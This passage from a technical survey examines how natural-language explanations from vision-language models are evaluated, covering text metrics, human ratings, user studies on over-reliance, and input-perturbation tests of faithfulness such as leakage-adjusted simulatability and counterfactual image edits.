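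An explainer given only the answer scored 17.97 on VQA-X but only 8.75 on e-SNLI-VE. Ambsdorf attributes the difference to the number of possible answers. VQA-X has 3,129, so an answer can carry up to $\log_2 3129 \approx 11.6$ bits of information, and "surfing" or "bathroom" is enough to guess most of the usual rationale. e-SNLI-VE has three labels, so a label carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, which is enough to choose a template but not to fill it in. Adding the statement to the input raises the e-SNLI-VE score to 19.15. The text that makes a rationale guessable therefore differs between datasets, and a fair baseline should get all the text that the full explainer gets.

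In one e-SNLI-VE item, the statement is that a person is at a diner, ordering an omelette. Every version of the explainer with access to the features mentioned that the person was riding a horse.

| What the explainer receives | "A person is at a diner, ordering an omelette" (contradiction) | "There is a group of people waiting outside" (entailment) |
|---|---|---|
| Features, question and answer | Someone "cannot be riding a horse and ordering an omelette at the same time" | "A group of people are waiting outside on the sidewalk" |
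| Question and answer only | Someone "cannot be at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time" | "A group of people are waiting outside in a park" |
| Answer only | "A man cannot be sitting and standing at the same time" | "A man is a person" |

The blind model's sentence about the diner is absurd, since a diner is a restaurant. But in the original wording, both models' sentences begin with "a person cannot be" and end with "at the same time". Ten of the blind sentence's fifteen words also occur in the full model's sentence, and BLEU gives credit for all ten. In the other item, the blind model invented the park. Ambsdorf noticed that explainers without features often add such details and that the metrics do not detect this.

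BERTScore is especially easy to misread because even very bad explanations get high scores. The answer-only explainer learned little more than one standard sentence per label but still scored 75.0 on e-SNLI-VE, compared with 81.6 for the full model. A reader who didn't know this baseline might think 75 out of 100 was a decent result.

### How well metrics predict human judgment

Researchers use these metrics as a cheap substitute for human raters, so it matters how well the two agree. *e-ViL* compares them on 3,566 generated explanations using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a metric ranks the explanations in the same order as the raters and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

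| Metric | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| CIDEr | 0.245 | 0.404 | 0.133 | 0.093 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |

BERTScore has the highest overall correlation with the raters' ranking, 0.293, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in that ranking. Agreement is best on VQA-X, where rationales are short and predictable, and worst on VCR, where BLEU's correlation with human judgment was not statistically significant. Kayser and colleagues suggest that VCR's explanations are more complex and speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing.

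Part of this disagreement is noise in the ratings, because each explanation had at most three raters. Averaging over hundreds of explanations removes much of that noise, but the metrics still often rank whole systems differently than raters do. On VCR, FME had the highest combined automatic score in *e-ViL*, but raters scored e-UG higher (65.1 against 58.5). On VQA-X, PJ-X had a much higher BLEU-4 score than RVT (22.7 against 17.4) but a slightly lower human rating.

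Plüster and colleagues found a larger discrepancy between BERTScore and human ratings when they compared two sizes of OFA-X on VCR. The larger model had a slightly lower BERTScore (79.5 against 79.8) but a higher human rating (77.8 against 68.9).

OFA-X, one of the most convincing explainers of its time, also does surprisingly badly against the GPT-2 baseline that doesn't see the image. On e-SNLI-VE, OFA-X scored 18.6 on METEOR and 80.9 on BERTScore, while the baseline scored 18.7 and 81.1. These are the two metrics that agree best with human raters overall. OFA-X scored much higher on CIDEr (115.4 against 80.4), but that metric's correlation with human judgment on this dataset is only 0.133.

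### Leaving out the wrong answers

Most published scores cover only explanations of correct answers. For simplicity, *e-ViL* treats any explanation that justifies an incorrect answer as false. Its explanation score $S_E$ is the average over correctly answered items, and its overall score is $S_O = S_T \cdot S_E$, where $S_T$ is the answer score (usually accuracy).

Plüster and colleagues calculated OFA-X's scores with and without the explanations it gave for wrong answers. Including them lowers its CIDEr score on VQA-X only from 116.2 to 112.7, because the model makes few mistakes there. On VCR, where it gets 28.8% of the questions wrong, CIDEr falls from 48.5 to 20.2. People who use such a system don't know which answers are correct, so they also read the explanations that the higher score leaves out.

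Text-generation metrics cannot properly assess explanations of a model's wrong answers, because they measure similarity to a reference and the only reference available is a human rationale for the correct answer. A faithful explanation of an error would score badly for differing from that rationale. An explanation that supported the correct answer, and so contradicted the model's own, would score better.

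The filter also complicates comparisons between models, because each is judged only on the questions it answered correctly. PJ-X answered 39.0% of VCR questions correctly and e-UG 69.8%, so PJ-X was probably judged on easier questions. Kayser and colleagues considered using only questions that all four systems had answered correctly, but decided against it because this would have favoured questions the weakest model could answer and made the benchmark harder to reuse for later models.

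### What raters are asked

Kayser and colleagues did not trust the metrics, so they based the main results of *e-ViL* on human ratings. For each system and dataset, they sampled 300 items that the system had answered correctly and had crowd workers rate the explanations.

1. The worker sees the image and the question and chooses an answer. If the choice is wrong, the rating doesn't count.
2. The worker then sees two explanations of the correct answer, one by the system and one by an annotator, without knowing which is which.
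3. For each explanation, the worker answers the question "Given the image and the question/hypothesis, does the explanation justify the ..."
4. The options are yes, weak yes, weak no and no, which count as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.
5. The worker also marks any shortcomings. The explanation may not justify the answer sufficiently, it may describe the image incorrectly, or it may make no sense.

Three workers rate each explanation, and its score is the average of their ratings. If they choose yes, weak yes and no, the explanation gets $(1 + 2/3 + 0)/3 \approx 0.56$. Across the three datasets, e-UG averaged 68.5 out of 100, RVT 62.8, FME 60.1 and PJ-X 59.2, while the human explanations averaged 79.3.

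This is a careful protocol for measuring whether an explanation justifies an answer. The instructions rule out explanations that merely restate the statement, which should exclude those that just combine the question and answer into a sentence. But workers know only the model's answer and explanation, so two models that give the same answer and explanation get the same rating, even if one used the rackets in the image and the other relied only on the word "sport".

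The instructions also advise workers to think of their own explanation before reading the two they are given, and to use it as a standard. This makes the ratings more consistent, but it also means that workers measure plausibility, because they reward explanations that resemble their own reasons. If a model relied on something no person would think of, an explanation that accurately reported it could only receive a lower rating for doing so.

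RVT's result suggests that plausible text can score well with little help from the image. RVT beat PJ-X and FME on average, and Kayser and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's ability to learn convincing explanations "without much anchoring on the image". They did not have workers rate the blind baseline, so the study does not directly measure how well a system can score from text alone.

### When people prefer the generated explanation

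Plüster and colleagues followed nearly the same protocol for OFA-X, with at least five workers per item, and also asked workers directly which of the two explanations was better.

| Dataset | Preferred OFA-X | No preference | Preferred the human explanation | Mean rating, OFA-X | Mean rating, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 43.9% | 25.0% | 31.1% | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 41.1% | 24.4% | 34.0% | 85.7 | 85.0 |
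| VCR | 26.4% | 20.2% | 53.4% | 68.9 | 87.6 |

On VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE, workers preferred the generated explanations more often than the human ones, although the mean ratings were nearly equal. On VCR, which requires more speculation about people's motives, workers strongly preferred the human explanations.

These ratings are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the workers in the later study were more generous. Human explanations received 76.2 points on e-SNLI-VE and 84.5 on VQA-X in *e-ViL*, and about nine points more on e-SNLI-VE in the later study. Compared with the human explanations in its own study, e-UG was 7.3 points behind on e-SNLI-VE, while OFA-X was 0.7 ahead. That 8-point improvement is still large, but smaller than the 16.8-point difference between their raw ratings.

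OFA-X was sometimes compared with poor human explanations. In one e-SNLI-VE item, the model has to judge whether the image shows a baby wearing a hat. The human explanation is a garbled sentence that appears to argue against its own label, and workers gave it 0.40. They gave 0.93 to OFA-X's explanation, which said that a baby wearing a hat "is part of the overall description of the baby in a stroller". OFA-X received a photograph, not a description, and had presumably learned this wording from annotators who were comparing two sentences. Because the explanation refers to something that was not in the input, it can hardly be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. But it does say that the baby is wearing a hat, which the workers could see was true.

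When raters prefer a generated explanation to a human-written one, their preference is evidence that the generated one reads well and fits the picture. The human explanations were never about the model, so the preference doesn't show that the model explains itself better than people could explain it.

### Do explanations help people judge a system?

An experiment can measure how an explanation affects people's judgment of the system, rather than asking whether they find it convincing. If explanations reflected how a model works, they should help people notice what the model can't do and when it is wrong.

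#### Systems that cannot see colour

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) gave three systems that explain their answers (NLX-GPT, Uni-NLX and PJ-X) some images in greyscale, so that the systems could not recognise colours. The 160 participants saw every image in colour and didn't know that the systems had received some in greyscale. Half saw only the systems' answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall.

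The 128 items came in equal parts from VQA-X and CLEVR-X, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple objects such as cubes and cylinders. For half of the items, the system received the image in greyscale. Sieker and colleagues used only items that the system answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in greyscale, so they could attribute each error to the missing colour. They expected the explanations to expose this defect and lower the ratings for colour recognition, or at least not raise them.

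The table shows the mean ratings for greyscale images, first without and then with explanations.

| System and dataset | Recognises colours | Recognises shapes | Overall competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT, CLEVR-X | 1.69 → 1.93 | 2.08 → 2.95 | 1.68 → 2.13 |
| Uni-NLX, CLEVR-X | 1.84 → 2.27 | 2.31 → 2.89 | 1.91 → 2.21 |
| NLX-GPT, VQA-X | 1.73 → 2.36 | 2.23 → 2.70 | 1.64 → 1.96 |
| PJ-X, VQA-X | 1.71 → 2.25 | 2.08 → 2.53 | 1.60 → 1.88 |

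Explanations raised every rating by a statistically significant amount, including the one for colour recognition. Participants who saw explanations judged about 90% of the greyscale answers to be wrong, but they still rated the system higher than participants who saw only the answers.

In one item, NLX-GPT was asked what season it is in a photograph of a green park. Given the image in greyscale, it wrongly answered "fall", "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The greyscale image had no colour information, but trees are usually green, and "green" often follows "trees" in the training data. A participant looking at the colour photograph sees green trees and reasonably concludes that the system detected their colour too. In CLEVR-X, the question often contains the colour, so the explainer only has to repeat it.

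The title of the paper is a little stronger than its results. The higher ratings for shapes may be accurate, since a system can recognise a cube in greyscale, and in CLEVR-X the explanations raised the ratings for shapes more than those for colours. All the averages in the table also stayed below 3, so participants did not, on average, think these systems were good. When PJ-X received images in colour and answered correctly, showing its explanations even lowered its competence rating from 4.50 to 3.71, probably because they were worse than those of the other systems. But the colour ratings moved in the wrong direction for every system, although Sieker and colleagues considered this defect easy to spot.

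#### Clinicians reading chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied how 85 doctors and medical students made decisions with the help of an AI system. The participants had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays. The system suggested a single finding for each one, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. Kayser and colleagues selected the cases so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time.

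Participants saw 20 cases in each of four conditions, in random order:

- the suggestion alone;
- the suggestion with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the X-ray that mattered most to the classifier;
- the suggestion with a generated explanation in words;
- the suggestion with both.

Kayser and colleagues told participants that the suggestions came from four different AI systems, but the same classifier made them all. The explainer was trained on MIMIC-NLE, a dataset of sentences from radiologists' reports, and took the predicted finding and the classifier's image features as input. To keep participants motivated, the researchers doubled the pay of the best-performing 20%.

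Explanations in words led to significant over-reliance, with people accepting the system's suggestions when they shouldn't have. Adding a saliency map reduced the problem, and the combination was the most useful of the three types of explanation. One possible reading is that the map gave participants something to check the sentence against.

Three radiologists also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its content was clinically correct. Kayser and colleagues distinguish this from faithfulness, because a sentence can be true of the X-ray without describing what the classifier did. The effect of an explanation depended on whether its correctness matched that of the system's suggestion. A poor explanation helped participants notice the error when the system wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, but participants were more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion of bleeding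 in the lungs when it came with a good explanation. Poor explanations of correct suggestions made people doubt those suggestions.

This suggests that better explanations are not always safer. The explanations that helped the clinicians were those that got worse when the suggestion was wrong. There is no particular reason to expect this from an explainer trained on radiologists' sentences. If developers improve the text without tying it more closely to the classifier, they may produce more of the convincing explanations of wrong findings that misled people in this study.

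### What raters notice and metrics miss

Human ratings are still useful because raters can see the image, so they can notice when an explanation describes something that isn't there. Text-generation metrics can't detect this.

In the greyscale experiment, Sieker and colleagues asked participants to rate how consistent each explanation was with the image, again from 1 to 5, and also calculated BERTScore (here on a scale up to 1).

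| System and dataset | Consistency with the image, colour → greyscale | BERTScore, colour → greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT, CLEVR-X | 4.53 → 1.53 | 0.76 → 0.74 |
| Uni-NLX, CLEVR-X | 4.59 → 1.74 | 0.75 → 0.74 |
| NLX-GPT, VQA-X | 4.53 → 1.85 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| PJ-X, VQA-X | 3.63 → 2.02 | 0.71 → 0.70 |

The ratings fell sharply, while BERTScore hardly changed. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because all the greyscale answers were wrong and participants may have marked down the explanations for that reason too. But the wrong answers barely affected BERTScore either. Its correlation with the consistency ratings was 0.28 on VQA-X and practically zero on CLEVR-X.

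*e-ViL* reports similar evidence from ordinary images. Workers marked 20.4% of RVT's explanations as untrue to the image but only 15.9% of e-UG's, which is consistent with e-UG receiving much more information about the image. They marked 25.0% of PJ-X's explanations as untrue, even though its BLEU-4 score on VQA-X was nearly as high as e-UG's.

Human ratings are most informative when raters judge separately whether each claim in an explanation is true of the image. A general question about whether the explanation justifies the answer mixes accuracy with how well the explanation reads and whether the rater would have given the same reason. A false claim does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful, since the task model may have misread the image in the same way. But if an explainer often mentions things that aren't in the image, users have good reason to suspect that it is guessing from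 the text.

Raters can catch this kind of guessing only when the guess is wrong. If a blind explainer writes that someone is riding a wave on a surfboard, raters will agree for most photographs of surfers, but not for the photograph of the dog. A random sample of test items contains few photographs like the one of the dog, so it is worth deliberately adding more.

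## Testing an explainer by changing its inputs

A tester can also change the image or the question and see how the explanation changes. These tests need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work even when its internals are secret. It makes sense to start with the easiest test, which needs no human rationales, and leave those that require careful editing until last.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. A network could compute its answer in one way and its explanation in another, and the two could still agree. They ran several such tests on the same 11 language models and five tasks, and the results differed widely between tests.

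### The same question with similar images

If an explainer has only learned which sentence goes with a question, it should write much the same sentence whatever the image shows. Sammani and colleagues test for this with what they call a retrieval-based attack:

1. CLIP, a network that can compare texts with images, finds the $K$ images that best match a question.
2. The model receives the same question with each image and generates $K$ explanations.
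3. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each explanation into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning.
4. The score is the average cosine similarity between these vectors. Two sentences with the same vector have a similarity of 1, and negative values count as 0.

With $v_i$ as the vector for explanation $i$, the score is

$$s = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \max\left(0, \cos(v_i, v_j)\right)$$

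Suppose $K = 3$ and the question is "Is this a healthy meal?" The images show a salad, a vegetable soup, and a burger with chips. The model writes "it has a lot of vegetables", "there are vegetables in the bowl" and "the food is fried". If the similarities (invented here) are 0.85 for the first two explanations, 0.35 for the first and third, and 0.30 for the second and third, the score is $(0.85 + 0.35 + 0.30)/3 = 0.50$, or 50 on the paper's scale. An explainer that wrote "it has a lot of vegetables" all three times would score 100.

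The score measures similarity, but Sammani and colleagues call it a "distance" and say that lower is better. This is confusing because a low distance would mean that the explanations are nearly identical, which is the problem the test is meant to catch. Their printed formula also divides by $K$ instead of the number of pairs, and these are equal only when $K = 3$. The published scores are probably true averages, since they hardly change between $K = 5$ and $K = 10$, whereas dividing by $K$ would have made them more than double over that range.

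The table gives NLX-GPT's scores. For image bias, the procedure is reversed, with one image and several similar texts.

| Dataset | Text bias, K = 5 | Text bias, K = 10 | Image bias, K = 5 | Image bias, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 47.84 | 46.26 | 44.56 | 44.99 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 67.16 | 65.69 | 39.79 | 37.95 |

On e-SNLI-VE, the explanations change less when the image changes than when the statement does. This is consistent with the dataset's known templates, which an explainer can partly fill by copying from the statement. The comparison is rough, though, because the retrieved images may resemble each other more than the retrieved statements do.

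The main problem with the test is that similar images can deserve the same explanation. The salads in three photographs can all be healthy "because there are a lot of vegetables", so even an explainer that relied on the contents of each photograph would get a high score. The score also depends on how many images are retrieved. ACT-X has no questions, so CLIP retrieves images similar to a given image. For the same model, the score is 63.78 with five images, 55.08 with ten and 48.19 with fifteen, presumably because the later ones are less alike.

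Sammani and colleagues didn't report a score for human rationales or for any other model, so it's hard to say whether 47.84 is good or bad. A blind baseline, which writes the same explanation whenever the question and answer are the same, would provide an upper reference point. The paired photographs in VQA-X would also make a fairer test, because an explainer should give different reasons for "yes" and "no" even when the photographs are similar.

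A low score shows only that the explanations vary. An explainer that captioned each image and ignored the answer would also score low, as would one that invented a different detail each time.

### Guessing the answer from the explanation

Explain-predict, also from Sammani and colleagues, tests whether an explanation supports the answer it came with. A text classifier receives the question and the explanation, but not the answer or the image, and has to predict the answer. Given "What animal is this?" and "it has a long neck and black spots", it should predict "giraffe". They trained the classifier on human rationales, then measured how often it predicted correctly from human and generated explanations.

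| Who wrote the explanations | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.35% | 93.10% | 65.09% |
| NLX-GPT | 77.82% | 73.43% | 48.14% |

The human score serves as a rough ceiling. When the classifier fails on a generated explanation, the explanation may be irrelevant or support a different answer. But it may also be a good explanation that makes sense only with the image, such as "because of the look on her face".

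A test of the explainer should have the classifier guess the model's own answer, because otherwise a clear explanation of a wrong answer counts as a failure. NLX-GPT's score on e-SNLI-VE is very close to its accuracy there (73.91%), which suggests that Sammani and colleagues had the classifier guess the correct answer instead.

An explanation can easily score high by leaking the answer without giving a reason for it. Uni-NLX's "there is cake on the table" would let the classifier predict "cake". The templates in e-SNLI-VE leak the label too. In one of NLX-GPT's failure cases, the explanation for an entailment is that a man reaching for something on the window "is the same as" a man reaching for something on the window. This gives no reason, but the classifier would very likely predict the label because "is the same as" is a typical phrase for entailment. Human explanations score lowest on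 ACT-X, perhaps partly because annotators had to avoid naming the activity and so leaked less, although that dataset also has hundreds of possible answers.

The score also includes answers that the classifier could have guessed from the question alone, which are common in visual question answering.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) correct for both problems in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps a person or another model predict the system's answer. Their simulator is a language model (T5) that learns to predict the task model's answers. During training, they sometimes hide the input or the explanation so that the simulator can later predict the answer from either one alone.

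For each item $i$, the simulator predicts the task model's answer $\hat{y}_i$ three times: from the input $x_i$, from the explanation $\hat{e}_i$, and from both. The notation $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]$ means 1 if it predicts correctly from the input alone and 0 otherwise. An explanation counts as leaking ($k_i = 1$) if the simulator can predict the answer from it without the input. Hase and colleagues then calculate the average benefit of the explanations separately for the non-leaking group ($k = 0$) and the leaking group ($k = 1$), each with $n_k$ items:

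$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\,k_i = k} \left(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\right)$$

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\right)$$

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer.

| Group | Items | Correct from the input alone | Correct with the explanation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
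| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | +25 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 8 | −20 points |

The simulator predicts 88 answers correctly with the explanations, 16 more than without them. Its accuracy rises by 25 percentage points when the explanation gives away the answer but falls by 20 points when it doesn't. The LAS score weights these two groups equally, so it is only $(25 - 20)/2 = 2.5$.

Hase and colleagues tested text-only models. The results below are for multiple-choice common-sense questions.

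| Source of the explanations | Simulator's accuracy with explanations | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.11% | 14.73 |
| A joint model that explains its chosen answer | 92.31% | −1.31 |
| A system that writes an explanation for every option, then chooses | 88.53% | 10.32 |

The joint model's explanations are the best of the three by accuracy, better even than the human ones, but they don't help at all by LAS. Explain-predict lacks the correction that LAS makes, so it could easily rank explainers in the wrong order.

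A good explanation can leak the answer, because a good reason for an answer often makes the answer obvious. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time on this dataset and 97% of the time on e-SNLI. When they had crowd workers rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could guess the answer from the explanation alone, while LAS scores didn't correlate well with the ratings. People seem to like explanations that give away the answer, which is another reason to be cautious about human ratings.

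The correction for leakage is incomplete. Within the leaking group, explanations that restate the answer still count as helpful wherever the simulator couldn't have guessed the answer from the input. In the example, if the non-leaking explanations had made no difference, the LAS score would still have been 12.5, all of it from leaked answers. The simulator is also an imperfect substitute for a person. When three of the researchers took its place on 600 items, their item-level LAS scores correlated with the simulator's at only 0.29. For a vision-language model, the simulator would also need the image as input.

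A high LAS score shows that the explanations carry useful information about what the model will answer, but it doesn't show why the model gives that answer. The explanation "They are holding tennis rackets" helps anyone predict the answer "tennis", even if the model based that answer on the word "sport".

### Contradictory explanations

Another approach is to compare a model's explanations with each other. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* gives an example in which a model answers two questions about the same image. It says that there is an animal because there is a dog, but that there is no Husky because there is no dog.

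Such contradictions are hard to find by hand, and three manual searches found none. The paper's automated search takes an explanation the model has given, generates sentences that contradict it, and uses a second network to propose new inputs that might lead the model to produce one of those sentences. Applied to a text-only model trained on e-SNLI, the search started from 9,824 test items and found 1,044 contradictory pairs, of which 540 were distinct. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new inputs were realistic, so about 443 of the distinct pairs, equal to 4.5% of the test items, would have realistic inputs. One pair consists of the explanations "Snowboarding is done outside" and "Snowboarding is not done outside".

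The rate of 4.5% is a minimum, because the search counted a contradiction only if the model produced one of the prepared sentences word for word. Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) improved the search with external knowledge bases and applied it to stronger models. Models with better explanations did not necessarily produce fewer contradictions.

A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but the fault may lie in how the model answers rather than in its explanations. The model may have detected the dog when it processed the first question and missed it when it processed the second, in which case both explanations would be faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency necessary for faithfulness, but this example suggests that even that is slightly too strong.

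The absence of contradictions shows very little. An explainer that always gave the same vague reason would never contradict itself.

### Words that change the answer but go unmentioned

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, insert a word or short phrase into the input and check whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the inserted text evidently affected the answer, so the new explanation should mention it.

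In their example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the model has to judge the statement "A tall person in a suit". It answers "neutral". When they change the statement to "A tall person in a blue suit", it answers "contradiction", which is reasonable. But its explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention blue.

They tested four kinds of text-only model on three datasets. The highest failure rate was on common-sense questions, where an insertion changed the answer for 67.45% of the items. In 87.54% of these cases the explanation didn't contain any of the inserted words, so the explanation failed the test for $0.6745 \times 0.8754 \approx 59\%$ of all items. The highest rates on the other two datasets were 37% (e-SNLI) and 52%. Joint models were not consistently better or worse than models that produce answers and explanations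 separately.

These percentages depend on how many insertions the tester tries. Atanasova and colleagues tried four candidate insertions at each of four positions, and they would probably have found more failures with more attempts. Matching exact words could also have missed paraphrases, but they found none when they checked 800 explanations by hand.

A failure is fairly strong evidence that the explanation left out something important, but not proof, because the insertion may have shifted the model's attention to another part of the input that the explanation does mention. Some insertions also make little sense ("a semi-formal drummer"), and it's debatable what a good explanation would be for those. An explainer can also pass the test by repeating the whole question, including the inserted word. Tests on large vision-language models use the same logic with cues, such as a suggested answer.

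Atanasova and colleagues also turned explanations into new inputs. If a reason was enough for the original answer, the model should give the same answer when it receives that reason as input. In one task, the model has to pick the sentence that contradicts common sense. It correctly picked "Monkeys have long necks" over a sentence about giraffes, and generated the explanation "Monkeys have short necks." When the researchers replaced the giraffe sentence with this explanation, the model instead picked "Monkeys have short necks" and generated the explanation that monkeys have long necks. Up to 40% of explanations on this task failed the test. This method only works when an explanation can replace part of the input, which is rare in visual question answering.

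### Altered questions and images

Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, applied these ideas to visual question answering. They used VQA-X and A-OKVQA to test explainers built on DistilGPT2, the small text generator that NLX-GPT also uses. They either replaced words in the question with near-synonyms or removed from the image an object that neither the question nor the answer mentions.

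Some of the resulting explanations are very bad. Asked why a woman was wearing goggles, the model answered that it was to protect her eyes. When "wearing" was changed to "using", it answered "to photograph because the woman is using a camera". The model also correctly answered that a photograph was not old, because a man in it wore modern clothing. After the people were removed from the image, it still answered "no" but explained that the photograph "is in black and white". The photograph was in colour, and black and white would in any case suggest that it was old.

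The effects across the datasets are harder to interpret. Compared with making one noun plural, rewording the question lowered the BLEU-2 score on VQA-X by 4% and the METEOR score on A-OKVQA by 1.9%. Removing an object from the image lowered the explanations' correctness score to 2.20 on VQA-X and 1.93 on A-OKVQA. Two other methods, which disturb the image without removing anything, left this score at or above 2.72 on VQA-X and 2.22 on A-OKVQA. The model's accuracy after object removal was 70.1% on VQA-X and 33.3% on A-OKVQA, a few points lower than with the other two methods.

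Most of these scores measure how closely an explanation resembles a human one, so they don't count contradictions. This is a serious problem for the altered images, because Yeh and colleagues removed objects that the human explanation mentions. If the human explanation cites a dog and the dog has been removed, a faithful explanation should no longer mention the dog, but it would lose points for leaving it out.

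One of their examples shows that an explanation can be faithful even when the model's reasoning is poor. The model answered that a photograph did not show the ocean, and its explanation cited a dog in the water. When the dog was removed, the model changed its answer to "yes". Yeh and colleagues take this as a sign of spurious correlation, and the presence of a dog is a poor basis for deciding whether a photograph shows the ocean. But this is also evidence that the explanation was faithful, since removing what it cited changed the answer.

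The replacement words are not always equivalent either. In one question, "event" became "invitational", which usually means a sports competition. The model's answer changed from "yes" to "no", which may have been reasonable, but its explanation that there were no people in the picture was false.

#### The proposed remedy

Yeh and colleagues try to make models less sensitive to wording by adding background knowledge to the question. They have GPT-4o write a short statement about the question's main concept, for example that events are organised gatherings of people, and train the model on questions with these statements attached. With the added knowledge, the model again answered "yes" to the question about the invitational, giving the explanation "there are people dressed up". They report that explanations became more consistent overall.

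The test may overstate how well the remedy works. In the published examples, the added statement describes the original word ("events"), although the model receives the altered question. A deployed system would have only the user's wording. The statements can also be irrelevant, as when GPT-4o responded to a question about a dress by describing the one whose colours caused a viral argument in 2015. Even when the remedy works, it makes explanations more stable, and a stable explanation can still be a shortcut. Yeh and colleagues applied the remedy only to altered questions, not to altered images.

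### Changing the evidence an explanation cites

A better image test would change what the model's explanation cites and then judge the new explanation against the edited image. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) automates this test. In one example, a model identifies a racket and cites its strings as the reason. After an image editor replaces the strings with a solid, paddle-like surface, the model gives the same answer and still refers to the strings.

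A separate step checks that the edit is mostly confined to the intended object. A language model then judges whether the new answer and explanation both fit the edited image. The answer doesn't always have to change. For example, if a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windshield, and the edit removes the headlights, the model can still answer "car" and pass, as long as its explanation no longer mentions the headlights.

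Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of six general vision-language models tested on 300 image-question pairs, passing 60% of the time. The others passed between 44% and 57% of the time. Answers generally matched the edited images more often than explanations did. After the first edit, Gemini's answer matched the new image in 71% of cases and its explanation in 61%, so it sometimes corrected the answer but still cited evidence that was no longer in the image.

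The automated verdicts are reasonably reliable. Two people agreed with each other on 88 of 100 cases, and the automated verdict matched theirs in 83 of those 88. But scores vary with the choice of judge. Gemini's score fell from about 0.60 to about 0.54 when GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3 as the model that selects the evidence and judges the results. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 with another Gemini model as judge and 0.56 with Qwen3.

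A failure doesn't prove that the explanation was unfaithful, since the model may have mistaken the edited surface for strings. A pass is even weaker evidence. According to Ding and colleagues, it means only that the test found no inconsistency. Suppose a model answers "tennis" because the question contains the word "sport", then describes whatever tennis equipment it can see. If an edit removes the rackets, the model will cite the net instead and pass.

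| Test | Failure it detects | An unfaithful explainer that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-based attack | The explanation stays the same when the image changes | One that captions each image |
| Explain-predict | The explanation doesn't fit the answer | One that restates the answer |
| Leakage-adjusted simulatability | The explanation adds little beyond giving away the answer | One that gives a good reason the model didn't use |
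| Search for contradictions | Two explanations contradict each other | One that always gives the same vague reason |
| Inserted words | The explanation omits a word that changed the answer | One that repeats the whole question |
| Reworded questions | The explanation changes although the meaning doesn't | One that relies on the answer alone |
| Edits to the cited evidence | The explanation cites something no longer in the image | One that describes the image accurately, whatever led to the answer |

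## Comparing what drove the answer with what drove the explanation

If a model answers "tennis" because of the people and the net, an explainer that reports the model's reasons should depend on the people and the net too. Several researchers test this by using an attribution method to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, doing the same for the explanation, and comparing the results. The test doesn't need human rationales or edited photographs.

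Ambsdorf gives the most detailed argument for it. An explainer that reliably describes a task model has to imitate it to some extent, because the explanation must change whenever the basis for the task model's answer changes. If the explanation depends on something that made no difference to the answer, the explainer is using information that the task model didn't use. The explainer also can't be reliable if its explanation is unaffected by something the answer depends on. The attributions for the answer and the explanation should therefore be similar over many inputs.

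### Three attribution methods

Grad-CAM scores each region of an image by combining the values of the network's internal features with gradients, which show how much an output would change if a feature changed slightly. These scores can be wrong when a feature has already had its full effect. Suppose the output for "tennis" rises as more of the net becomes visible, but stops rising once half of it is visible. In a photograph of the whole net, the gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the net a score of zero even if the net produced the entire output.

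Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

If the score in the example is $f(x) = \min(2x, 1)$, where $x$ is the visible share of the net, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The net's attribution is then 1, which is the whole score. The result depends on the baseline, and researchers still disagree about which one to use.

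Shapley values come from game theory. They measure how much the output changes when one part of the input is added to a subset $S$ of the other parts, averaged over the subsets:
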